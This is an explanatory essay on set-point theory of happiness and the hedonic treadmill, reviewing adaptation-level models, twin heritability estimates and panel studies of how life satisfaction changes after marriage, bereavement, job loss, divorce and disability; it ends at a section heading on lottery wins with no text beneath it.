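# Set-point theory of happiness and the hedonic treadmill

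## What the theory claims and how it began

Set-point theory is a psychological explanation of why people's happiness seems to change so little over their lives. According to the theory, each person has a usual level of happiness, largely inherited, and returns to it after good or bad events. Someone might be happier for a while after a wedding or a pay rise, or less happy after a divorce or an injury, but would eventually be about as happy as before. The theory grew out of an older, bleaker idea called the hedonic treadmill, in which everyone returns to the same neutral point and striving never brings a lasting gain in happiness.

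Set-point theory claims that each person has a stable level of happiness, that this level is largely inherited, and that people return to it after life events. Each claim could be true without the others. Someone's happiness might hold steady for thirty years because their job, marriage and health did too, and we couldn't infer from that how they would respond to losing one of them. A strongly inherited level might still drop permanently when a spouse dies. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, similarly point out that high heritability in twin studies would not mean that people return to a fixed level whatever happens to them.

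### Measuring happiness

Psychologists mostly use the term "subjective well-being" rather than "happiness", meaning how well a person's life goes by their own report. The psychologist Ed Diener proposed a definition in 1984 that has a cognitive part and an affective part. The cognitive part is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life, and the affective part is how often they have pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The OECD's guidelines for official surveys (2025) add eudaimonia, roughly the sense that one's life has meaning and purpose, but the debate over set points has been almost entirely about satisfaction and feelings.

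Surveys usually measure life satisfaction with one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Headey (2007), in *Happiness*, uses such a question from a long-running German survey and concedes that a single item is not the most valid measure available, though reviewers have judged it reasonably reliable. The question is cheap and easy to repeat, and according to the OECD, close to 90% of its member states now collect data on life satisfaction. To measure feelings, researchers often subtract a person's score for unpleasant feelings from their score for pleasant ones to get an "affect balance". Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, report a version that runs from −5 to 5, with zero as the neutral point. A life satisfaction score of 5 out of 10 has no such fixed meaning, so the claim that people return to neutral is easier to test on feelings than on satisfaction.

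### Helson's adaptation level

The idea of a neutral point came from the study of perception. The American psychologist Harry Helson began with colour vision in the 1930s. In *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, Edwards (2018) traces how Helson's theory spread to the rest of psychology and eventually to economics. Its main concept is the adaptation level, the level of a stimulus that feels neutral to someone because of what they are used to. A box feels heavy if its weight is above the lifter's adaptation level and light if it is below. Helson took the adaptation level to be an average of the stimuli a person has met. A week of moving furniture raises this average, so a box that used to feel heavy now feels light.

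Helson thought the same principle would apply well beyond perception. If it applies to pleasure, things feel good when they are better than usual, and the feeling fades as people get used to them.

### Brickman and Campbell's treadmill

Brickman and Campbell (1971) coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill" in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. Their premise was that the laws of sensation also govern what people get from money, prestige and even pleasures that have no outside scale. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) quotes and criticises this premise. In Brickman and Campbell's account, anything better than a person's adaptation level, an average of their past experiences, gives pleasure, and anything worse gives displeasure. Each new experience shifts that average towards itself, so the feeling fades and the person needs ever better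 things to stay pleased.

Brickman and Campbell argued that people compare their present circumstances with their own past, one part of their life with other parts, and themselves with the people around them. They considered this last comparison especially powerful. A salary can please someone because it is higher than last year's and still disappoint them because a colleague earns more. Social comparison makes the treadmill harder to escape, because a pay rise that everyone gets leaves each person's relative position unchanged.

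They drew severe conclusions. Luhmann and Intelisano quote them as saying that pleasure is "by its very nature transient" and that the only way off the treadmill is "abandoning all evaluative judgments". Short of that, a low adaptation level helps, because nearly everything then counts as an improvement. This is why they remarked that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", provided that the adult thinks back to it now and then. For society, this implies that no policy can raise a population's well-being for long, because people will adapt to whatever the policy gives them.

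The essay contains no new data on how happy people were. Its argument extends laboratory findings to life outside the laboratory, although Headey later credited the pair with having "shown" that people usually return to a baseline after major events. Klausen and colleagues object that this treats getting used to unemployment or wealth as the same sort of process as getting used to a bright light, when the former also involves judgement, coping and help from other people. The remark about childhood can be checked directly. Veenhoven (1991), in *Is Happiness Relative?*, reviewed the available surveys and found that earlier hardship does not make people happier later.

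### The arithmetic of adaptation

Helson's average has an odd feature: a splendid dinner last year counts for as much as a splendid dinner last week. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, therefore set out a version, already in wide use, that gives recent experience more weight:

AL(t) = a X(t−1) + (1 − a) AL(t−1)

Here X is the level of the person's circumstances, AL is the adaptation level, t counts periods of time, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of adaptation. If a is 1, people compare the present only with the previous period. If a is 0, the formula reduces to AL(t) = AL(t−1), so the adaptation level never moves and there is no adaptation. Frederick and Loewenstein themselves say that past stimuli would then have no influence. Luhmann and Intelisano mistakenly write that with a at 0 people compare the present with the mean of everything before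 it, as in Helson's theory. No fixed value of a gives that mean, because a would have to shrink with each new experience, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on.

How a person feels then depends on the gap between circumstances and adaptation level:

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t))

The function f turns the gap into a feeling. It is zero when the gap is zero and never falls as the gap grows. The constant c stands for whatever is good or bad about an experience apart from any comparison. Frederick and Loewenstein's examples are pizza and sex, which are usually pleasant even when they are no better than average.

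Suppose someone's circumstances have long been at 10, then rise to 20 and stay there. Let a be 0.5, and let f return the gap itself. The last column adds a constant of 2 from the time circumstances rise.

| Period | Circumstances X | Adaptation level AL | Contrast X − AL | Feeling u, with c = 2 from period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
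| 3 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 |

Each period removes half of the remaining contrast, or in general a share *a* of it. Without the constant, the person's feeling returns to zero even though circumstances are twice as good as before, which is the treadmill in its pure form. With the constant, the feeling settles at 2. This is a lasting gain only if the constant is new, because someone who already had the same 2 points before the rise would start and end at 2. So more of something a person already has may leave no lasting gain, while a new kind of good, such as a first close friendship, may leave one.

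The speed of adaptation matters about as much as the end point. With a at 0.1 instead of 0.5, about 3.5 of the original 10 points of contrast would remain after ten periods. If each period is a year, some of the extra happiness would last at least a decade, which is a long time to call temporary.

Frederick and Loewenstein give an example of how the same circumstances can feel good or bad. An encyclopedia salesman used to selling three sets a day sells five on Tuesday and is pleased (+2). He sells twelve on Wednesday and four on Thursday. When he sells five again on Friday, his adaptation level has reached 6 and he is disappointed (−1).

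They also distinguish this kind of adaptation from desensitisation, in which the neutral point stays the same and a person reacts less to everything. A prisoner in a seven-foot cell is miserable at first, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better to him. If his neutral point shifts, he becomes less miserable and starts to care a good deal about the extra two feet. If he is desensitised instead, he becomes less miserable but does not care about either cell. Both changes would look like recovery on a happiness scale, but only the shift in his neutral point leaves him with a reason to improve his situation.

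Real reference points can change more slowly than the formula predicts. Frederick and Loewenstein mention Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 and, to judge by their memoirs, felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with the wealth they had lost decades earlier. They would have adapted if their reference point had been a weighted average that favoured the recent past.

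Another problem is that the formulas describe feelings, but the data are ratings. As early as the 1950s, critics of Helson argued that his subjects still felt weights the same way and had only changed what they called "heavy", though Helson rejected this. The same doubt applies to happiness surveys. If paralysed people and a comparison group both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, they may be equally happy. But the paralysed group may be rating themselves against other paralysed people, or against the despair they felt just after the injury, in which case the researcher will overestimate how far they have adapted. Behaviour gives a partial check. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1995 experiment in which injured veterans put a finger in water at 48 degrees Celsius. Those with severe past injuries kept it there for 58 seconds on average, against 27 for those with milder ones, so more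 had changed than how they labelled pain. But the severely injured veterans may have felt the same pain and believed that people should put up with more of it.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

Seven years after the essay, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) published the study that made the treadmill famous, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*. They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the previous year. Based on adaptation-level theory, they expected a lottery win to add little to happiness, because ordinary pleasures should seem weaker after the thrill of winning and the new pleasures that money buys should wear off.

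On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls and, as predicted, took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The accident victims showed a different contrast effect. They idealised their past, which did not make them happier in the present. A second study found that the lottery results did not come from differences between people who do and do not buy tickets, or from interviews that drew attention to the lottery.

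The victims scored 0.86 points below the controls, which Diener and colleagues calculate as about 0.75 standard deviations, a large difference by the usual conventions in psychology. Writers often wrongly retell this as a finding that all three groups were about equally happy. Stasiuk's *Hedonic Treadmill*, for instance, says that they reported similar, moderate levels of life satisfaction. The original researchers were impressed that the victims were above the midpoint of the scale and happier than one might have expected. But that is evidence of how badly outsiders predict life with paralysis, not that anyone has returned to their earlier level of happiness.

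The lottery half of the study has a different weakness, its small sample. With 22 people in each group, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference were at least 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. Even if winning had made people substantially and permanently happier, this comparison would quite likely have missed it.

Neither half of the study can show a return to an earlier level of happiness, because the researchers interviewed each person only once and had no measurement from before the event. Showing a return requires following the same people from before the event until well after it. The victims' score of 2.96 could mean that they had fallen much lower and were recovering, that they had dropped to that level and would stay there, or that they had been less happy than the controls all along. For the winners, the second study makes it a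 little less likely that a difference between ticket buyers and other people explains the result, but it is still a comparison between groups. Researchers have since re-examined the question in lottery studies with larger samples.

### From a shared neutral point to a personal one

The treadmill theory's least supported claim was that everyone returns to neutral. Veenhoven found that people are typically positive about their lives. On the affect balance scale, where zero is neutral, all eight countries that Diener and colleagues list for the early 1980s had averages above zero, from 0.33 in Russia to 2.33 in Canada. If people do return to a baseline, it is usually above neutral, and there is no reason to think it is the same for everyone.

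Headey and Wearing (1989), in *Personality, Life Events, and Subjective Well-Being*, built a theory around personal levels. They had interviewed people in the Australian state of Victoria in 1981, 1983, 1985 and 1987, starting with 942 and keeping 649 to the end. Some were persistently happier than others. Headey later recalled that the researchers were more surprised to find that the same kinds of events kept happening to the same people. Those who had many good events in one period tended to have many in the next, and the same was true of bad events.

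Their explanation, which they called dynamic equilibrium, starts from personality. Extraverted people tend to have more well-being, and neurotic people, those prone to anxiety and low mood, tend to have more distress. Well-being and distress are only loosely opposed, so someone high on both traits has plenty of each. The same traits also affect what happens to people. Extraverts experience more good events, neurotic people more bad ones, and people who are open to new experience more of both. Each person therefore has a normal level of well-being and a normal pattern of events, and their well-being changes only when events depart from that pattern. One new friend, for example, changes little for a sociable woman who makes friends every year, but might make a recluse much happier.

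In the treadmill account, which follows Helson, a person's neutral point moves towards their circumstances. The dynamic equilibrium model holds instead that the personal level stays the same, and that events return to normal along with feelings. Stable happiness is therefore not necessarily a sign of adaptation. A person may report the same score every year because their circumstances and the events in their life change little from year to year.

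Headey and Wearing did not attribute well-being to personality alone, and in their data life events had an additional effect. The theory is weakest at explaining recovery from a lasting change. A normal run of events after a permanent disability does not undo the disability, so it is unclear why the person should return to their old level of well-being. Researchers now usually call the theory set-point theory, a name that comes from the psychologists David Lykken and Auke Tellegen. Their 1996 twin study tied each person's level to genes in general and not just to a few personality traits.

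## How much of a person's usual happiness is inherited and stable

The claim that the set point is about 80% inherited comes from Lykken and Tellegen's twin study. The figure covers only the part of happiness that stays the same over the years, which is perhaps half of what a questionnaire measures on any one day. Like every heritability estimate, it describes differences between people, not the share of any one person's happiness that comes from their genes.

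### How twin studies work

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins should be genetic.

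The standard model splits the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share due to gene effects that simply add up, C is the share due to surroundings that twins have in common, such as their parents' income, and E is everything that makes twins differ, including errors of measurement. The correlations between twins should then be:

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

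Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)).

Skaug, Waaktaar and Torgersen (2026), in *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, applied this kind of model to 2,879 Norwegian twins, questioned up to three times between ages 12 and 22. In the first round, identical twins correlated .50 and fraternal twins .21. The formula gives a heritability of 58%, but it also gives a C of −.08, and a share can't be negative. This was small enough to be sampling error, so they set C to zero and refitted the model, which put heritability at 48%. Twin studies of adults also tend to find that C is close to zero, so growing up in the same home seems to do little to make people similarly happy later on.

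The twin method assumes that parents pair up at random, but Luhmann and Intelisano note that spouses tend to have similar levels of well-being. This could make fraternal twins genetically more alike than the model assumes, so the heritability estimate would be too low. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, the estimate would be too high. Studies of twins who grew up apart help with this second problem, because similar treatment at home cannot explain why those twins are alike.

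### The Minnesota twins

Lykken and Tellegen (1996) included some twins of this rare kind in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*. They gave the well-being scale of a personality questionnaire to about 1,500 pairs, mostly middle-aged and born in Minnesota.

| Twins | Pairs | Correlation | Half the identical twins' correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, reared together | 647 | .44 | – |
| Identical, reared apart | 75 | .52 | – |
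| Fraternal, reared together | 733 | .08 | .22 |
| Fraternal, reared apart | 36 | −.02 | .26 |

Identical twins were about as similar in well-being whether or not they had grown up together. The correlation was .52 for the 75 pairs raised apart and .44 for those raised together, a gap that could easily be chance with so few pairs raised apart. Lykken and Tellegen therefore attributed 44% to 52% of the differences in well-being to genes.

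The fraternal twins don't fit the additive model. For twins reared together, the formula gives a heritability of 72%, which exceeds the identical twins' correlation of .44, and a shared-environment share (C) of −.28, though a share of variance can't be negative. If gene effects added up, the fraternal twins' correlation should have been at least .22. It was .08, which is nearly four standard errors too low, given a standard error of about .04 with 733 pairs. The correlation of −.02 for fraternal twins reared apart adds little evidence, because with 36 pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.35 to .31.

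Lykken and Tellegen's explanation was that happiness is "emergenic", meaning that it depends on a whole configuration of genes, much as a lock opens only with the full combination. Identical twins share the entire configuration, while fraternal twins, or a parent and child, rarely do. Such a trait could be strongly genetic without running in families, which is how Lykken described happiness in *The Psychologist* (2001).

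The same pattern could arise if fraternal twins compared themselves with each other, so that the more cheerful twin made the other feel gloomy by contrast. The pattern is also weaker in the Norwegian study, where the fraternal correlation was only slightly below half the identical one in all three rounds, so an additive model fits those twins fairly well.

### Where the 80% comes from

Someone's score on a given day reflects their long-term level and also things that will pass, such as a bad week or a careless answer. Lykken and Tellegen wanted to know the heritability of the long-term level alone, so they used 79 pairs of identical twins who had taken the test twice, about ten years apart. A twin's first score correlated .50 with their own second score, and .40 with the other twin's second score. In other words, your identical twin's score from ten years ago predicts your happiness today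 80% as well as your own score from ten years ago does:

.40 / .50 = .80

The retest correlation of .50 means that about half of the variance in scores was stable. Genetic differences accounted for 80% of that stable half, or about 40% of the total variance.

Their other calculation divided .48, the midpoint of .44 and .52, by an assumed stability of .60, which again gives .80. This result depends heavily on the assumed stability. Using the .67 they observed over 4.5 years would give about 72%, while using the ten-year figure of .50 would give 96%. The first calculation is uncertain because it used only 79 pairs. With a sample that small, the true value behind the .40 could plausibly be anywhere from about .20 to .57, so the data from these twins alone are consistent with a heritability of either 40% or 100%.

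Later estimates have nevertheless been fairly close to 80%. Skaug and colleagues found that about 40% of the variance in well-being was stable over roughly four years, and that genes accounted for 81% of this stable part, or about 32% of the total. *Swedish Well-Being* (2026) cites a genetic share of 60% to 70% for the stable part, and estimates in the studies that Luhmann and Intelisano review range from 70% to 95%. I would be surprised if the true figure were below half, but the one small sample behind the 80% estimate can't support such a precise figure.

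Lykken himself sometimes described the result misleadingly. He told the *New York Times* in 1996 that "about half of your sense of well-being is determined by your set point", but no twin study can support a statement like this about one person.

### Later estimates

Røysamb and Nes (2018) report in *The Genetics of Well-being* that well-being measured on a single occasion has an average heritability of 32% to 41%. This is slightly lower than the usual 40% to 50% for personality traits. Momentary feelings are even less heritable, at 0% to 35% in the studies that Luhmann and Intelisano cite.

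Heritability has no single true value because it is the share of the differences between people that genes account for. If people's circumstances become more varied, that share falls even if genes have the same effects as before. In the Norwegian study, heritability was 48% and 46% in the first two rounds but 26% in the third, when the twins were nearly 20 on average. Perhaps they had begun to lead more separate lives, though the study could not distinguish ageing from differences between birth cohorts or survey rounds. *Child Wellbeing during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) describes an adult study in which the heritability of quality of life fell early in the pandemic, as genetic variance shrank and environmental variance grew.

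Twin studies also usually compare people within one country, so they leave out whatever makes some countries happier than others. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, simulated twins for the whole world to include these differences. Skaug and colleagues put worldwide heritability at 31% to 32%.

Studies of DNA find much smaller effects than twin studies do. Common genetic variants account for roughly 4% to 6% of the differences in well-being, and the 300 or so places in the genome that researchers have linked to it jointly explain about 1%. Rare variants or combinations of genes could explain some of the gap, or the twin estimates could be too high. In *Neighborhood context, genetic influences, and life satisfaction*, Harerimana, Liu and Ruks (2025) compared siblings directly in 760 pairs of German fraternal twins, using a polygenic index, a score that adds up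 many small genetic effects. Twins with a higher index tended to be more satisfied with their lives. The link was strongest in moderately deprived neighbourhoods and weaker in both better-off and very deprived ones.

### Stability over time

The correlation between people's happiness scores at two times falls as the interval grows, then levels off near .30, according to the meta-analyses that Luhmann and Intelisano review. If people only fluctuated briefly around a fixed level, the correlation would be about as strong over twenty years as over two, so the fall means that part of people's happiness changes slowly, over years. Another part hardly changes at all, since the correlation levels off above zero, and this is the best evidence here for a set point. But for personality traits the correlation levels off near .60, so happiness is much less stable than the traits that are supposed to keep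 it steady.

In one of these meta-analyses, stable influences account for 52% of the variance in life satisfaction and 42% of the variance in affect, compared with 83% of the variance in personality. These shares probably exclude measurement error, which would explain why they are higher than the correlations. Stable influences include lasting circumstances, so they need not be genetic.

In the Australian panel that Headey and Wearing used, Diener and colleagues found that long-term levels of unpleasant feelings were considerably more stable than those of pleasant feelings. A person might therefore have something like a set point for unpleasant feelings but not for pleasant ones.

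Correlations show whether people keep their relative positions, but not how much each person changes. Fujita and Diener (2005) measured individual change in a large German panel study by comparing each person's average life satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. Averaging over five years removes most of the effect of passing moods. Diener and colleagues report that 24% of people had changed significantly, and that 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 5% of people would appear to have changed by chance alone, so most of the 24% probably did change.

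Three quarters of the sample showed no significant change, which fits set-point theory reasonably well. But a test based on five scores from each end of the study will miss many moderate changes, so we can't conclude that happiness stayed the same for all of these people.

### Trying to be taller

The average level of a highly heritable trait can still rise, because heritability concerns the differences between people, and an improvement that reaches everyone can leave those differences as they were. Height is even more heritable than happiness, yet average height in much of Europe has risen by around ten centimetres since the nineteenth century, largely thanks to better food and less disease. Lykken and Tellegen suggested that trying to be happier might be "as futile as trying to be taller", but adults stay the same height because their bones have stopped growing, not because height is heritable.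 Happiness is also less stable than adult height, which barely changes over ten years, whereas the twins' happiness scores correlated only .50 over the same interval.

Happiness can shift for a whole population too. Brown and Rohrer (2019), in *Easy as (Happiness) Pie?*, point to Greece, where average well-being on a scale from 0 to 10 fell from 6.3 in 2005–2007 to 4.9 in 2012–2014. The country's economy collapsed in that time, while the population's genes can hardly have changed.

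Genes can also affect happiness through things people can change. For example, exercising and persisting with personal goals are both partly heritable tendencies. In an earlier analysis of the Norwegian twins, heritability was 47% to 55% for the number of bad events that people may partly bring about themselves, such as being let down by a friend, and 12% to 25% for those outside their control. This resembles Headey and Wearing's idea that personality shapes what happens to people. If someone's genes make them unhappy by leading them to quarrel with friends, learning to quarrel less could make them happier, even though the effect would count as genetic in a twin study.

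We also can't infer from heritability whether people recover from a loss. Suppose some event permanently lowers happiness by a full standard deviation and has happened to 1% of the population. It then accounts for only about 1% of the variance in happiness (.01 × .99 × 1²), so a twin study could find high heritability even if nobody ever recovered. Lykken and Tellegen found that income, education, marital status and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3% of the variance, but for the same reason, any of these could still matter a great deal to the people it affects.

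Lykken later withdrew the comparison with height. He called it mistaken in *The Psychologist* in 2001, and in Time's *The New Science of Happiness* (2005) he said, "I made a dumb statement in the original article." He added that people can make themselves much happier or unhappier. He may never have believed the strong version, that people must return to their set point. Two months after the paper came out, he told *New York Times* readers that regular small pleasures, such as good meals and gardening, would keep them above it.

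### The 50-10-40 division

In *Pursuing Happiness* (2005), Lyubomirsky, Sheldon and Schkade wanted to counter the pessimism that genetics and hedonic adaptation had encouraged. They attributed 50% of the differences in people's long-term happiness to a genetic set point, 10% to circumstances and 40% to intentional activities, such as exercising or pursuing personal goals. Self-help books and coaches used their pie chart, usually to claim that 40% of your happiness is under your control.

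The 40% for activities was calculated by subtracting the shares for genes and circumstances from 100%, rather than measured directly. Brown and Rohrer show how fragile this remainder is. It includes measurement error, so if a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, 20% of the variance is noise and at most 20% is left for activities. The 50% for genes is doubtful too, because the model is about long-term happiness, for which twin studies suggest a heritability of 70% to 80%. At 80%, the same subtraction would leave 10% for activities. The subtraction is also valid only if the three factors are independent, which they are not if genes partly determine who exercises.

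The 10% for circumstances rests largely on American surveys from the early 1970s. In one of these, six variables (age, income, education, race, sex and stage of family life) explained 8% of the variance in 1972 and 11% in 1973. These variables leave out health and working conditions. When Brown and Rohrer reanalysed the data with 15 to 18 variables, the share rose to between 18% and 26%, although a more cautious modern method gave estimates from 2% to 18%.

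Even if the percentages were correct, we could not infer from them how much happier a person could become. A method that reliably makes people much happier would explain none of the variance in happiness if nobody used it, and almost none if everybody did. It would explain the most if about half the population used it, though it would work equally well in all three cases. So neither the 40% figure nor a corrected figure of 10% is good evidence about whether people can make themselves happier.

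In their reply, *Revisiting the Sustainable Happiness Model and Pie Chart* (2019), Sheldon and Lyubomirsky mostly agreed. They accepted that 40% was probably too high and that the chart had "outlived its usefulness", but pointed out that they had originally called the numbers approximate. They still hold that people can make themselves lastingly happier, but concede that the effects are smaller than they once thought and take considerable effort. They also suggest that people have a range of potential well-being rather than a single set point. A range helps explain why identical twins can differ in happiness, but unless someone specifies its width, almost any change in a person's happiness would fit it.

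## Whether people return to their baseline after major life events

To learn whether people recover from a major event, researchers have to follow them through one, because heritability estimates can't show this. Nobody knows in advance who will lose a spouse, so researchers survey thousands of people every year and wait for such events to happen. Much of the evidence comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984. Its interviewers return to the same households each year and ask mostly about work and income, but they also ask everyone aged 16 or over the usual life satisfaction question.

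### How a panel study tests the return

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, used the first 15 years of this panel, with over 24,000 people, to study marriage and widowhood. They sorted each person's yearly scores into three periods. The baseline covers all years at least two years before the event. The reaction period is the year before the event, the year of the event and the year after it. The adaptation period is everything later. They then fitted this equation:

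life satisfaction = b0 + b1 × reaction + b2 × adaptation + error

"Reaction" and "adaptation" are each 1 during the period they name and 0 otherwise. A woman who averages 7.0 in her single years, 8.0 around her wedding and 7.2 afterwards has a b0 of 7.0, a b1 of 1.0 and a b2 of 0.2. If people return to their baseline, b2 should be zero on average. To support that conclusion, the estimate should be precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect. Set-point theory also implies that b2 should be near zero for almost everyone, so the researchers estimated how much it varied between people.

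Before doing this, they subtracted the average score for that year in each part of the sample. Otherwise, a national change of mood, like the slump in East Germany in 1991, could have looked like a reaction to getting married.

### Marriage and widowhood

| | Marriage | Widowhood |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,761 | 513 |
| Baseline, compared with the panel average | +0.29 | +0.09 |
| Change in the reaction period (b1) | +0.23 | −0.86 |
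| Change in the adaptation period (b2) | −0.006 | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation of b2 between people | 0.98 | 1.01 |

On average, people who married eventually returned to their earlier level of satisfaction. The margin of error for the average lasting effect runs from about −0.08 to +0.07 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. The temporary gain was also small, at 0.23 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Based on a curve fitted to the yearly scores, satisfaction returned to baseline about five years after the wedding.

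Long-term changes in satisfaction after marriage varied widely around the average. Someone who started with an average score would move from the 45th percentile of satisfaction to the 75th if their later change was one standard deviation above the mean, and drop to the 23rd if it was one standard deviation below. People who became much more satisfied around the wedding mostly stayed that way, and the change around the wedding correlated .88 with the change in later years. Gains tended to be larger for people who had been less satisfied before, perhaps because a lonely person has more to gain from a companion. Lucas and colleagues concluded that marriage can give people a new baseline, and that the rises and falls happen to cancel out in the average.

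Widowhood was much worse. Satisfaction was already half a point down in the year before the death, presumably because many spouses were ill by then. The later deficit of 0.40 points is an average over all years from the second onwards, including those in which people were still recovering. In the fitted curve, widows and widowers came closest to their baseline in the eighth year, when they were still 0.15 points below it. I wouldn't read much into the exact year, since a quadratic curve has to turn down again after its peak. But the recovery was clearly slow and, on average, nearly complete.

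### What counts as the baseline

The marriage result was controversial because married people are usually happier than single people in ordinary surveys. Zimmermann and Easterlin (2006), in *Happily Ever After?*, pointed out that many people counted as single in the baseline years were already living with a partner. In their sample of first marriages, 29% of observations from two or more years before the wedding came from cohabiting people. If moving in together makes people happier, the baseline already includes some of the benefit of marriage.

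A reanalysis of 21 years of the German panel compared people's satisfaction with a baseline from the years when they lived without a partner. Satisfaction was 0.18 points higher during cohabitation, 0.37 points higher around the wedding and 0.17 points higher from the second year of marriage. This suggests that having a partner brings a lasting gain and that the wedding adds a temporary one.

Cohabitation doesn't explain the disagreement, though. In *Do People Really Adapt to Marriage?*, Lucas and Clark (2005) had already controlled for it in a larger sample of 2,230 people. Cohabiting raised satisfaction by 0.08 points, and controlling for it moved the lasting change after marriage from −0.02 to 0.02 points, still about zero. They did find a lasting gain of about 0.13 points for people who married at around 38.

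Zimmermann and Easterlin attribute the difference to age. In their model, satisfaction falls by 0.017 points with each year of age, or 0.17 points over ten years. Someone who marries and is just as satisfied ten years later therefore counts as 0.17 points better off, which is about the size of the entire lasting gain. Lucas and Clark asked whether people return to their earlier level, and on average they do. Zimmermann and Easterlin asked whether people are happier than they would have been at that age without a partner. Set-point theory concerns the first question, but the second should matter more to someone deciding whether to marry.

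Two other objections matter less. People might look forward to a wedding years ahead, which would raise the baseline. But they were already 0.20 points above the panel average five or more years before marrying, compared with about 0.28 over the whole baseline period, so early anticipation can't have raised the baseline much. The original study also left out people whose marriages ended while they were in the panel. When Lucas and colleagues included them, the lasting change was −0.045 instead of −0.006.

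### People who did not have the event

The age problem is hard to solve by studying only married people, because their age and the length of their marriage increase together. Researchers also need to know how satisfaction changes in similar people who stay single. According to the UK Data Service, Yap, Anusic and Lucas did this with a British panel. They compared people's happiness after an event with their earlier happiness, and then with what it would probably have been without the event.

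Anusic, Yap and Lucas later applied the same idea to a Swiss panel. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites their study as evidence that marriage and unemployment have lasting effects. A return to the old score can therefore hide a lasting benefit if satisfaction would otherwise have declined.

*Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* describes a study in which cancer survivors reported personal growth in several areas of life, such as spirituality. People of the same age, gender and ethnicity who had not had cancer reported the same improvements, so it would be a mistake to attribute the survivors' growth to cancer.

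This also weakens the argument from the variation between married people. Some people in the German panel changed a lot over 17 years, whatever happened to them, so part of the 0.98-point spread would probably appear in people who never married. The high correlation between b1 and b2 doesn't show that marriage caused the spread, because both are measured from the same baseline. If a man's satisfaction had risen before his wedding for reasons unrelated to the marriage, both numbers would be high. The spread shows that individuals don't reliably return to their old level, but we can't tell how much of it marriage caused.

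### Unemployment, divorce and disability

The same four researchers studied job loss in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004). People's satisfaction fell sharply and then moved back towards the baseline, but on average it did not fully return, even after they found work again. What Works Wellbeing's chart of the results (2017) shows an average fall of less than a point, starting before the job loss. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time.

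The claim that unemployment lowers life satisfaction even after people find new work did not replicate in studies with better controls, according to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026). Satisfaction stays low while people are unemployed and largely recovers when they find a job. This is still evidence against the treadmill theory, which predicts that people will feel better while still unemployed and then unusually happy once they have a job, neither of which happens. People recover because their situation improves, which is closer to Headey and Wearing's idea that events return to normal.

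This may also explain an odd result in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues. In twenty years of the German data, they could not reject complete adaptation to a layoff but found little adaptation to unemployment among men. A layoff is an event after which many people soon have another job, while unemployment is a continuing condition.

Whether people return to their baseline after divorce depends on which baseline is used. Diener and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Lucas in which divorce brought a long-lasting fall in satisfaction. Zimmermann and Easterlin found that people who separated or divorced returned to roughly their level of satisfaction before they had a partner, and Clark and colleagues could not reject complete adaptation to divorce. These findings are compatible if people are somewhat happier with a partner, because they can then lose that gain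 without becoming less happy than they were before the relationship.

More recent German figures in Replication Index fit this explanation. People with a partner in 2008, 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.27, and those with none in any of those years averaged 6.70. Those who lost a partner between 2012 and 2016 averaged 6.36, but those who had lost one by 2012 and stayed single averaged 6.71. The immediate effect of the loss seems to fade, while the difference between having a partner and not having one remains. These are comparisons between groups, so part of that difference may have existed before anyone found or lost a partner.

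Disability has the largest effect of the five events. Diener and colleagues report that Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell moderately or severely and hardly recovered. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level, or nearly two points on the 0 to 10 scale if we use the standard deviation of 1.55 from the marriage study.

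Many of these people were old and in declining health, as Replication Index points out. If someone's illness gets worse every year, steady satisfaction could even mean that they are adapting, so the result is weaker evidence about young people with stable injuries. But Replication Index also cites a 2014 study by Bogart, in which people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied than people who acquired one later, and the number of years since the disability began did not explain the difference. If people adapted slowly but fully, those who had been disabled for decades should have been about as satisfied as those born with a disability.

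### Lottery wins and better houses

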